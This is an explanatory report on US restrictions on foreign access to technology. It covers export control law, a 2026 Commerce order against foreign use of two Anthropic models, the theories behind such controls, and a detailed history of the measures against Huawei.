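# US restrictions on foreign access to frontier AI models, and their precedents in chips, Huawei, TikTok and connected vehicles

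## How a government restricts technology by nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it first obtained an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not quickly identify which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order applied a law written for goods, and for designs and software that leave the country, to a service whose customers never receive a copy of the model.

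The June order was the latest of several US measures that restrict who can buy, sell or use a technology based on nationality. Since 2018 the US government has cut the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei off from many of its suppliers, told the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell the app or leave the US market, barred Chinese software from new cars and limited sales of the chips used to train AI. The June order extended such restrictions to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The terms used in these measures come mostly from export control, and much of the dispute over the order was about how broadly those terms apply.

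### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president power to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The president exercises this power mainly through the Commerce Department, as the congressional watchdog GAO explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

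The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an emailed drawing. It also covers deemed exports, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague has exported it to India. If the colleague holds a green card, there is no export, because the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees, as the Bureau explains in *Deemed Exports*. The rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which machines run.

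The item remains under American jurisdiction abroad. The EAR, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, define a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. A Malaysian data centre reexports its American servers if it sends them to Vietnam, and makes an in-country transfer if it sells them to another firm in Malaysia. Either act may need permission from the US government. Foreign direct product rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States but were made in a foreign factory with American technology or equipment.

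The regulations do not cover anything that is freely available to the public, except some encryption software and files for making guns. A published paper needs no licence, and apparently neither does an AI model that its maker posts for anyone to download.

### Items, users and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can apply a control to an item, a named user or a use. Its Commerce Control List describes items by their technical properties, and whether a shipment of a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations, to which it added 142 names in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*.

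A control on uses may not list any products. Section 744.22 of the EAR, which Commerce invoked in June 2026, requires a licence for any item under the regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or a handful of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security made that rule in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. An exporter can look up a chip's speed or a customer's name, but has to find out or guess what the customer intends to do with the item.

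Most serious controls combine different kinds of restriction. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies to advanced chips bound for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

A company's nationality is hard to define. The November rule uses the headquarters of the firm or its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. BIS tried another test in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which put any foreign firm at least half owned by companies on the Entity List under the same restrictions as its owners. It suspended that rule less than two months later, during trade talks with China (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and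 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). For a person, the test is citizenship or residency, which is more clearly defined but no easier to check online.

### What a licence requirement does

A licence requirement formally allows exports that the government approves. The exporter applies to BIS, which may refer the application to other agencies for a recommendation within 30 days. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

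The review policy attached to each control matters more than the procedure. BIS may start from a presumption of approval, weigh applications case by case, or start from a presumption of denial, as it does under section 744.22. The same licence requirement can therefore be a formality or close to a prohibition, and an administration can tighten or loosen it without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips.

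BIS approves most applications. In fiscal 2023 it handled 37,943 in an average of 38 days and denied 2 percent, Marine Link reported; *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics, 2026) put the share approved at 85 percent. By 2025 the number handled had fallen to about 30,500 and the average wait had risen to 62 days. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026 cited the rise from 38 to 62 days as proof of a breakdown, while BIS compared the 62 days with 60 in 2024 and saw no real change. Both comparisons are accurate, and together they show that most of the slowdown came before 2025. But the average excludes undecided applications, and the same letter cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, which for an exporter with a delivery date can have the same effect as a refusal.

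Licensing under the Entity List can change sharply without any change in the law. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the list, most of them for sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The Trump administration granted 16 new ones from April to December 2025, for unusual cases such as winding down a business in a sanctioned country.

Companies that export without a required licence face large fines, and individuals can go to prison. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over exports to a company on the Entity List. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the most the statute allows.

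### The is-informed letter

BIS usually creates a new licence requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also impose one on a single company by sending an "is-informed" letter. The name comes from several sections of the EAR that allow BIS to "inform" a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in a forbidden use. Each letter sets out the items or activities it covers and the review policy for applications, which can range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024).

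The letter is informal but powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made explicit that a letter can halt goods already in transit and cover items that are not on the Commerce Control List. Ignoring one is equivalent to breaching any other licence requirement, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks*. The Bureau does not publish the letters or invite public comment on them. A recipient's competitors can keep selling unless they have received letters too.

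Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and had often turned them into public rules later, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Using letters can be sensible because they take effect at once and can target one risky customer without burdening a whole industry. The order to Anthropic also took effect at once, but it covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce withdrew it by another letter 18 days later, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

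### Outbound and inbound restriction

Export controls are outbound restrictions, which stop foreigners from getting American technology. Inbound restrictions stop Americans from using foreign technology by banning its import, forbidding its sale or making its foreign owner give it up. Huawei has faced both, losing American components and American customers. The TikTok and car measures are inbound. The June order was outbound, which limits TikTok's value as a precedent for it.

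Four bodies of law do most of the work.

- ECRA and the EAR are the main basis for outbound controls on civilian technology.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions with foreigners, in either direction, once he has declared a national emergency.
- The ICTS rules, short for information and communications technology and services, let Commerce ban products from companies tied to a foreign adversary; BIS is using them to keep such technology out of cars from model year 2027.
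- Congress can legislate for a single case, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

### From the chip to the answer

A frontier model offers a government several places to intervene. In order, from the hardware to the finished output, they are:

1. Chips. Companies train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialised processors. These are physical goods with a buyer and a delivery address, the kind of thing for which export control was designed, and since 2022 BIS has decided which of them need a licence largely by measuring their performance.

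2. Rented computing. A Chinese company need not own a restricted chip if a data centre in a third country will rent it time on one. The chips stay where they are and the customer gets the use of them over a network. The November 2026 rule addresses this route.

3. Model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and they fit in a file. Whoever holds the file and has enough computing power can run the model without its maker's help or knowledge, so a control has to work before the first copy gets out. BIS wrote one into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

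4. API access. Here the customer sends prompts over the internet and receives answers, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can cut off an account at any moment, which makes access far easier to take back than a chip or a file. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, with no transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. The June letter treated it as one.

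5. The model's answers. A customer who collects enough of them can train another model on the collection and so copy part of the first model's ability through ordinary use, which engineers call distillation. Any control at this point depends on the company that runs the model, because only that company sees the questions and can limit or refuse the replies.

As a government moves down this list, it can rely less on customs officers and must rely more on what the provider knows about its users. A chipmaker has a manageable number of large customers. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the company had no quick way to sort them by nationality.

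### Main steps, 2018 to 2026

President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, so the November rule uses "SI semiconductors" to mean AI chips. Elsewhere, superintelligence still usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

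| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | President Trump signs ECRA into law. |
| May 2019 | Trump declares an emergency over foreign communications technology, the basis of the later ICTS rules; BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List. |
| May and August 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. |
| August 2020 | Trump issues an order against TikTok under IEEPA. |
| January 2021 | BIS adds controls on exports for foreign military intelligence. |
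| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip controls. |
| April 2024 | President Biden signs a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. |
| January 2025 | Commerce issues the connected vehicles rule; BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a control on model weights. |
| April 2025 | BIS restricts exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and its equivalents. |
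| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule. |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves some advanced chips to case-by-case review; a new joint venture takes over TikTok's US business. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary scheme for cooperation with AI companies on releasing frontier models. |
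| 12 June 2026 | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 26 June 2026 | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI. |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on rented computing takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

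## The reasons given for restriction, and the theory behind them

American officials have given several reasons for keeping technology from foreigners, or foreign technology from Americans, often more than one at once. Jon Bateman, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, devoted separate chapters of a 2022 guide to nine aims of US technology policy towards China. The research firm NSI's *US-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) lists these aims, which range from keeping a military edge to gaining general leverage over Beijing. Five arguments make up most of the public case for the measures in this history.

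### Five arguments

The denial argument is that American technology should not strengthen a rival's armed forces. ECRA lists this reason first, and its text in the U.S. Code allows the government to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. The same passage directs the government to consider the effect on the American economy and to use controls "only to the extent necessary".

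The lead argument is that some technologies speed up the development of others, so a country that is ahead can use its lead to get further ahead. An official who makes this argument does not have to show that a particular chip will end up in a missile. ECRA also gives the argument some support, since it directs the president to "maintain the leadership of the United States" in science, engineering and manufacturing.

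The dependence argument is that a rival government could order one of its companies to spy on American customers or cut them off. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described how the United States had become exposed in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (2021). He said the country had more than 35 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990, and that the two largest makers of telecoms equipment at the end of that decade were American and Canadian. He thought Americans had taken those advantages for granted.

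The data argument is that a foreign-owned app or device can collect information about Americans or influence what they read and watch. "Our strategic competitors see big data as a strategic asset," Sullivan told the same 2021 meeting, according to GRC World Forums. Bateman sensibly treats espionage and influence operations separately, because a foreign company could store all its data in the United States and still promote its government's views.

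Finally, the misuse argument is that some technologies are dangerous in anyone's hands. ECRA's provisions on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons come closest to this argument. With an AI model, the worry might be that a user of any nationality wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

### Which measures the arguments support

| Argument | Measures it supports | Measures it does not support alone |
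|---|---|---|
| Denial | Export controls on items, users or uses with military value | Import bans, forced sales |
| Lead | Broad export controls on technologies that help to develop others; subsidies at home | Import bans on finished products |
| Dependence | Import bans, limits on government purchases, support for other suppliers | Refusing to sell American goods to the rival |
| Data | Limits on data transfers, forced sales, bans on foreign-controlled services | Controls on chips or other hardware exports |
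| Misuse | Safeguards and checks that apply to every user | A ban on foreigners alone |

The denial argument cannot justify an import ban, because an American who buys a Chinese car does not give the Chinese army anything it lacked. Fear of Chinese equipment in American networks is no reason to stop selling chips to China, because ending those sales would not remove the equipment. A government that wants both kinds of restriction needs both arguments, as Washington did to keep Huawei's equipment out of American networks and cut off the company's suppliers.

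Of the arguments for restriction, misuse gives the least support to restrictions by nationality. A ban on foreigners shuts out millions of harmless people and lets in any American who means harm. American police may be able to investigate someone in Ohio more easily than someone in another country, which would be a reason to restrict access by location. But the deemed export rule also covers a foreign engineer who lives in Ohio.

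### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the United States tried to stay ahead mainly by innovating faster. Kilcrease called this the "run faster" strategy in *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security*. Export controls supplemented it by holding back the newest technology while allowing sales of older generations.

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS restricted advanced chip exports to China, Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

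Suppose the best American chip belongs to generation 10 and the policy is to keep China two generations behind. China may then buy generation 8, and when American firms reach generation 12, it may buy generation 10. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the government has no reason to relax the limit as technology improves. China is still restricted to generation 8 when American firms reach generation 12, so the gap doubles to four generations unless Chinese firms develop better chips themselves.

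Sullivan's second change in the same speech was to argue that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries as well as a preventive tool. He cited the sanctions that had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. This extends the denial argument far beyond the limited goal of keeping a particular component out of a weapon, because a government can always do more to harm an adversary.

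Officials described the policy with a phrase that suggested restraint. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (April 2023) promised to protect foundational technologies with a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. Foreign Affairs (2024) traced the idea to Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. But the phrase doesn't specify how to decide which technologies belong in the yard. Under the denial argument, the test is military value, while the lead argument supports controlling any technology that helps to develop many others. AI does that more than almost any other technology, so the controls were likely to expand.

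### How an issue becomes a matter of security

A government that calls something a security threat can often do things that voters and courts would not otherwise accept. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of the Copenhagen School of security studies, made this the basis of their theory of securitisation, which they set out most fully in a 1998 book. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, had earlier compared the word "security" with a promise or a bet: by saying it, an official does something, in this case claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary. The process has four parts:

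1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, presents an issue as a threat to survival.
2. The speaker identifies what the threat endangers, such as the state or its economy.
3. An audience accepts the claim. If it does not, the speaker has only tried to securitise the issue.
4. The government takes an exceptional measure that would have been hard to justify in ordinary politics.

A real danger and an invented one can both go through these four steps, so the theory does not imply that the threat is imaginary. Wæver warned that those in power can use the process for their own ends.

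The weakest part of securitization theory is its account of the audience. Scholars disagree about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies often change gradually. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, British prime minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. Some scholars therefore pay less attention to speeches and more to the routine work of agencies, which may treat something as a threat well before anyone publicly calls it one.

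### The 2012 report on Huawei

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published a report on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger, both warned American companies about the two firms, so the warning had support from both parties. The committee's investigators had interviewed company officials in China, and in September executives of both firms had testified at an open hearing, the first Chinese executives to appear before Congress, according to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*.

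US officials said the telephone and computer networks the country runs on were in danger. Ruppersberger told Reuters that China had the "means, opportunity, and motive" to use telecoms companies to do harm. Other officials feared that Huawei could send out software updates that copied vast amounts of data or shut networks down in a conflict.

The unclassified report gave no concrete evidence that either company had stolen American data, though the committee said a secret annex added to its concerns. People familiar with a separate 18-month review, ordered by the White House, told Reuters that reviewers had questioned nearly 1,000 buyers of telecoms equipment and found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China (NDTV, *White House-ordered review finds no evidence of spying by Huawei*). The White House denied that any classified inquiry had cleared a supplier. Reviewers did find Huawei's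 equipment "riddled with holes", and an independent expert who had found similar flaws blamed sloppy programming. One government researcher said his team had found deliberate back doors several years earlier. Huawei denied this.

Officials replied that they worried mainly about what Huawei could do in the future. This is a reasonable concern about equipment that stays in a network for years, but it is almost impossible for a company to disprove. Ruppersberger said that the burden of proof had been on the companies. In BBC News' *Huawei – leaked report shows no evidence of spying*, a ZTE executive objected that network security was a global problem rather than a Chinese one. China's Foreign Ministry urged Congress to "overcome biases", according to The Washington Times (2012).

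The audience included the administration, American companies and allied governments. The allies were divided over Huawei. Canada said Huawei could not bid to help build a secure government network, and Australia had already excluded Huawei from its national broadband project, but Britain said it had fully vetted the company's products and saw no security concern.

The committee recommended exceptional measures. It said that government systems should contain no Huawei or ZTE parts, that the administration should block the companies' mergers and takeovers, and that American firms should avoid doing business with them. These were only recommendations, and binding national measures came years later, so the report was an attempt at securitisation that had not yet fully succeeded. But the government had already barred Huawei from an emergency network for first responders in 2011, a year before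 the report, which supports the scholars who study agencies' routine decisions as well as speeches.

All three recommendations were inbound restrictions, which suits a report about dependence. The committee's argument that Huawei was a dangerous supplier did not show that selling to it was also dangerous.

### How a network hub becomes a weapon

Securitisation theory helps explain how governments win permission to restrict technology, but not why some can do it so effectively. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), traces their effectiveness to the structure of global networks.

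Networks such as banking and the internet consist of nodes (banks or servers, for example) and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A bank gains more from a messaging system that every other bank uses than from a better one that few use. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic, and leaving becomes hard because everyone else would have to leave too. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, with no political purpose.

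A hub gives a government power over others if the government has jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give it orders. The government can then collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the institutions to demand the exclusion of other countries.

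This differs from ordinary trade pressure, in which a large country closes its market or a country exploits another's reliance on it for a particular good. Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected dependence to become more equal as networks grew, which would make coercion less effective. Farrell and Newman found that major networks had instead become more centralised, though they accepted that the networks could change in the long term. Their theory does not cover commodities that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure.

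By 2025 commentators were applying the idea to AI, as in The Japan Times' *Weaponized AI interdependence* (2025). It fits a frontier model behind an API well, because the provider can both watch customers and cut them off. The provider can do neither once customers download the weights and run the model themselves. The June 2026 order was an attempt to create a chokepoint in an internet service, using export control law as the institution that Farrell and Newman had found missing. It could work only as long as customers had no good substitute for the model.

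The theory also helps explain why the United States feared Huawei, whose equipment could have given Beijing both kinds of power inside American networks. The United States already had this kind of leverage over others and was defending itself against the same thing.

### Rival readings

Critics doubt that these arguments explain US policy. In Chinese state media, Lamb (2022) attributed the Biden administration's strategy to a "Cold War mentality", which implies that the real goal is to hold back a competitor. Sullivan denied in 2023 that the restrictions were a "technology blockade" and said they covered a narrow range of technology. *The Tech High Ground* (2026), an essay in favour of American technological leadership, said the purpose was "not simply to 'beat' China" and called for cooperation on shared interests. This defence is more convincing when the aim is denial than when it is the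 largest possible lead. If the United States tries to stay as far ahead as it can in a technology that the whole economy uses, it will hold back Chinese civilian industry whether or not it intends to.

Others see the restrictions as protection for American industry. Gresser (2023) described the 2023 speech as a reply to critics who thought the administration had come close to economic nationalism and seemed indifferent to its allies' interests. The suspicion has some basis, since Sullivan's 2022 strategy combined export controls with $52 billion for American chipmaking. But Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, writing for Brookings, complained that the administration's approach was too narrow and called for decoupling from China. Protection also explains import bans much better than export controls, because a ban on Chinese cars shields American carmakers from competition, while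 a ban on selling chips to China deprives American chipmakers of customers.

A third suspicion is that restrictions are meant as leverage in trade talks, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule during talks with China gives it some support. Defenders can answer that leverage is a legitimate aim, since ECRA allows controls that further US foreign policy. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the weapon as a bargaining advantage. However, an official who uses a control as leverage must be willing to trade it away, which is hard to reconcile with telling the public that national survival depends on it.

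## Huawei: blacklisting a company and cutting off its suppliers

The House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but Congress did not turn that warning into law until 2018, when it barred the US government from buying the company's equipment. By 2020 Washington had also restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei, and then what a Taiwanese factory could make for it. Officials worked out much of the method as they went, using later measures to close gaps left by earlier ones.

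### Barring Huawei from government contracts

Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which also contained ECRA, has two parts. Since 13 August 2019, Part A has barred federal agencies from buying systems in which Huawei or ZTE equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since 13 August 2020, Part B has barred them from contracting with companies that use such systems, according to *Section 889 Policies*. A company that sells boots to the Army can therefore lose that business over Huawei equipment in its own offices, unless an exception or waiver applies. The ban also affects recipients of federal grants and loans, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Agencies Release Interim Final Rule Implementing First Phase of 2019 NDAA*.

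Congress defined the banned equipment to include products of "any subsidiary or affiliate" of the two companies, so Huawei could not avoid the ban by setting up a new firm. BIS did not do the same when it put Huawei on the Entity List the following year.

Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, ruling that Congress may decide how to spend federal money. A government has much more freedom in choosing what it buys than in telling private companies what to buy.

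### The Entity List entry of May 2019

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. American companies, and foreign companies handling American goods, now needed a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) explains that a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Removing one requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

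As its example of Huawei's conduct, the committee cited a 13-count indictment that included charges of breaking US sanctions on Iran. The published reasons do not mention spying. The Iran charges gave BIS grounds for an export control, which fears about Huawei's equipment in American networks had not.

BIS almost immediately softened the measure with a 90-day *Temporary General License* (2019), which it kept extending until August 2020. The licence let suppliers help keep existing networks running, update phones that customers already owned and share research on security flaws. The main beneficiaries included rural American carriers, as many as a quarter of which had Huawei equipment, according to their trade association. When BIS asked for comments in 2020, companies and trade groups wanted to keep the licence, while individual and anonymous commenters wanted to end it at once. BIS made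 the exemption for security research permanent and let the rest expire.

The listing quickly hurt Huawei's phone business abroad, because Google could no longer supply its apps and services for new models. But Huawei could still get advanced chips. *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a product made abroad was generally exempt from the rules if controlled American content made up less than 25 percent of it and the existing foreign direct product rule did not apply. Most of the value of a chip made in Taiwan came from outside the United States, even if the factory depended on American machines.

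### One chip under the foreign direct product rule

BIS closed this gap with a new rule in May 2020. The Kirin 9000, the processor in Huawei's top phone that year, shows how the rule worked.

1. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, designed the processor. HiSilicon was on the Entity List, and BIS had added a footnote to the entries for Huawei and its listed affiliates that applied the new rule to them.

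2. Chip designers depend on specialised software, much of it American. If HiSilicon used such software, its design became subject to US export controls even if its engineers never left China.

3. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many other firms, manufactured the processor in a factory with American equipment. The rule applied if equipment based on specified US technology was essential to production. BIS later explained that it counted equipment used at any stage as essential, including testing, so a single inspection machine could be enough.

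4. TSMC knew that the chips were for Huawei. It therefore needed a US licence to ship them from Taiwan to China, and BIS would presume that it should refuse.

5. Chips already in production before 15 May could still leave if TSMC shipped them before 14 September 2020.

These steps follow the worked example for a foreign chip factory in BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). Neither the seller nor the buyer was American, but TSMC complied because it could not easily replace its American tools. This dependence gave Washington the kind of chokepoint that Farrell and Newman had described.

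The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still have bought a standard phone processor from another designer, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines. On 17 August BIS extended the rule to items for Huawei's products "whether or not specifically designed by or for Huawei", in the words of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The extended rule also covered any transaction in which a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, accused Huawei of having "worked through third parties to harness U.S. technology" in a Commerce Department statement (2020).

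TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and stopped shipping in September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took up the capacity and TSMC's revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020. Huawei had no comparable replacement for TSMC, though the 16 months since the original listing had given it time to stockpile chips.

BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the August rule, also allowed case-by-case review of foreign-made items that could support only 4G or older telecoms. This was a small version of the "sliding scale" that Sullivan later rejected, since Huawei could still hope to buy older technology. Qualcomm won permission to sell it 4G phone chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Huawei's suppliers received 113 licences worth $61 billion, according to documents that Congress released in 2021.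 Actual sales may have been lower, since a licence only sets a limit, but the presumption of denial had large exceptions. BIS revoked some of the remaining licences in May 2024, including ones for Intel and Qualcomm.

### The Covered List and the cost of removal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, targeted purchases from Huawei rather than sales to it. In November 2019 it barred carriers from spending subsidies from its Universal Service Fund, which supports networks in places such as rural areas, on Huawei or ZTE equipment. Congress then told the commission to publish a list of equipment that posed an unacceptable security risk. The first Covered List, published in March 2021, included Huawei, ZTE and the three other Chinese manufacturers named in section 889.

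At first the list mainly determined what carriers could buy with federal subsidies. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped authorising new models of listed equipment. Most devices that use radio need FCC authorisation before going on sale in the United States, so this was close to an import ban on Huawei's new products. Models already approved could stay on sale, and equipment already in a network did not have to be removed.

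Congress paid smaller carriers to remove that equipment. It authorised $1 billion in early 2020 and later provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, so carriers initially received about 40 cents for each dollar they needed. In May 2024 the FCC told Congress that almost 40 percent of participating companies could not finish the work without more money. That December, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

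Removing the equipment cost a lot, given that it mostly served sparsely populated areas. This was partly because a carrier that removes a Huawei base station has to install a replacement, often on the same tower, and keep emergency calls working while it does so.

### Allied 5G networks

The United States also wanted its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Australia had done so in August 2018, before most of the American measures. Britain took longer to persuade, and in January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks, despite heavy American lobbying.

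Six months later Britain banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told carriers to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American warnings about spying had not persuaded the government to impose a ban. It did so now because its cybersecurity experts had concluded that the May 2020 chip rule would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, whose security they could not vouch for. Ministers estimated that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

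Washington could make TSMC obey almost at once, but it could only try to persuade other allies to replace working equipment, and they moved at different speeds. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020 and Canada announced a ban in May 2022. Germany waited until July 2024, when carriers agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace critical Chinese management software by the end of 2029. In June 2023 the European Commission found that only 10 of the European Union's 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude suppliers it considered high-risk.

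### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's annual reports show growth through 2020, a sharp fall in 2021 and then a slow recovery.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 |

Huawei's revenue rose by 19 percent in 2019 despite the Entity List entry, and fell by 29 percent in 2021, after it lost TSMC as a supplier. The timing suggests the chip rule did much more damage than the original listing. The high profit in 2021 is misleading, because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020.

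Phones account for most of the fall. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, according to the research firm IDC, and briefly outsold Samsung worldwide in the second quarter of 2020. In 2021 it shipped about 35 million, according to Canalys, another research firm. Part of this drop is due to the sale of Honor, which kept selling phones under its new owners.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The research company TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number generally means a more advanced generation). SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and could not buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and many American officials and analysts had not expected it to manage this so soon. However, TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre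 chips since 2018, and had made Huawei's Kirin 9000 with a more advanced 5-nanometre process in 2020. Three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei could make a good phone again, but with a processor from an older generation.

Observers disagree about how far Huawei has recovered. Fortune (2025) described the company as "thriving" after its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2024. But profit fell by 28 percent that year because of heavy investment, according to AP's *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%* (2025), and revenue growth slowed to 2.2 percent in 2025. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the continuing loss of access to advanced chips and Google's Android. Both accounts are fair, because Huawei survived the sanctions but its revenue in 2025 was still slightly below its 2020 level. If revenue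 had grown by 5 percent a year since 2020, it would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025, almost 30 percent more than it did.

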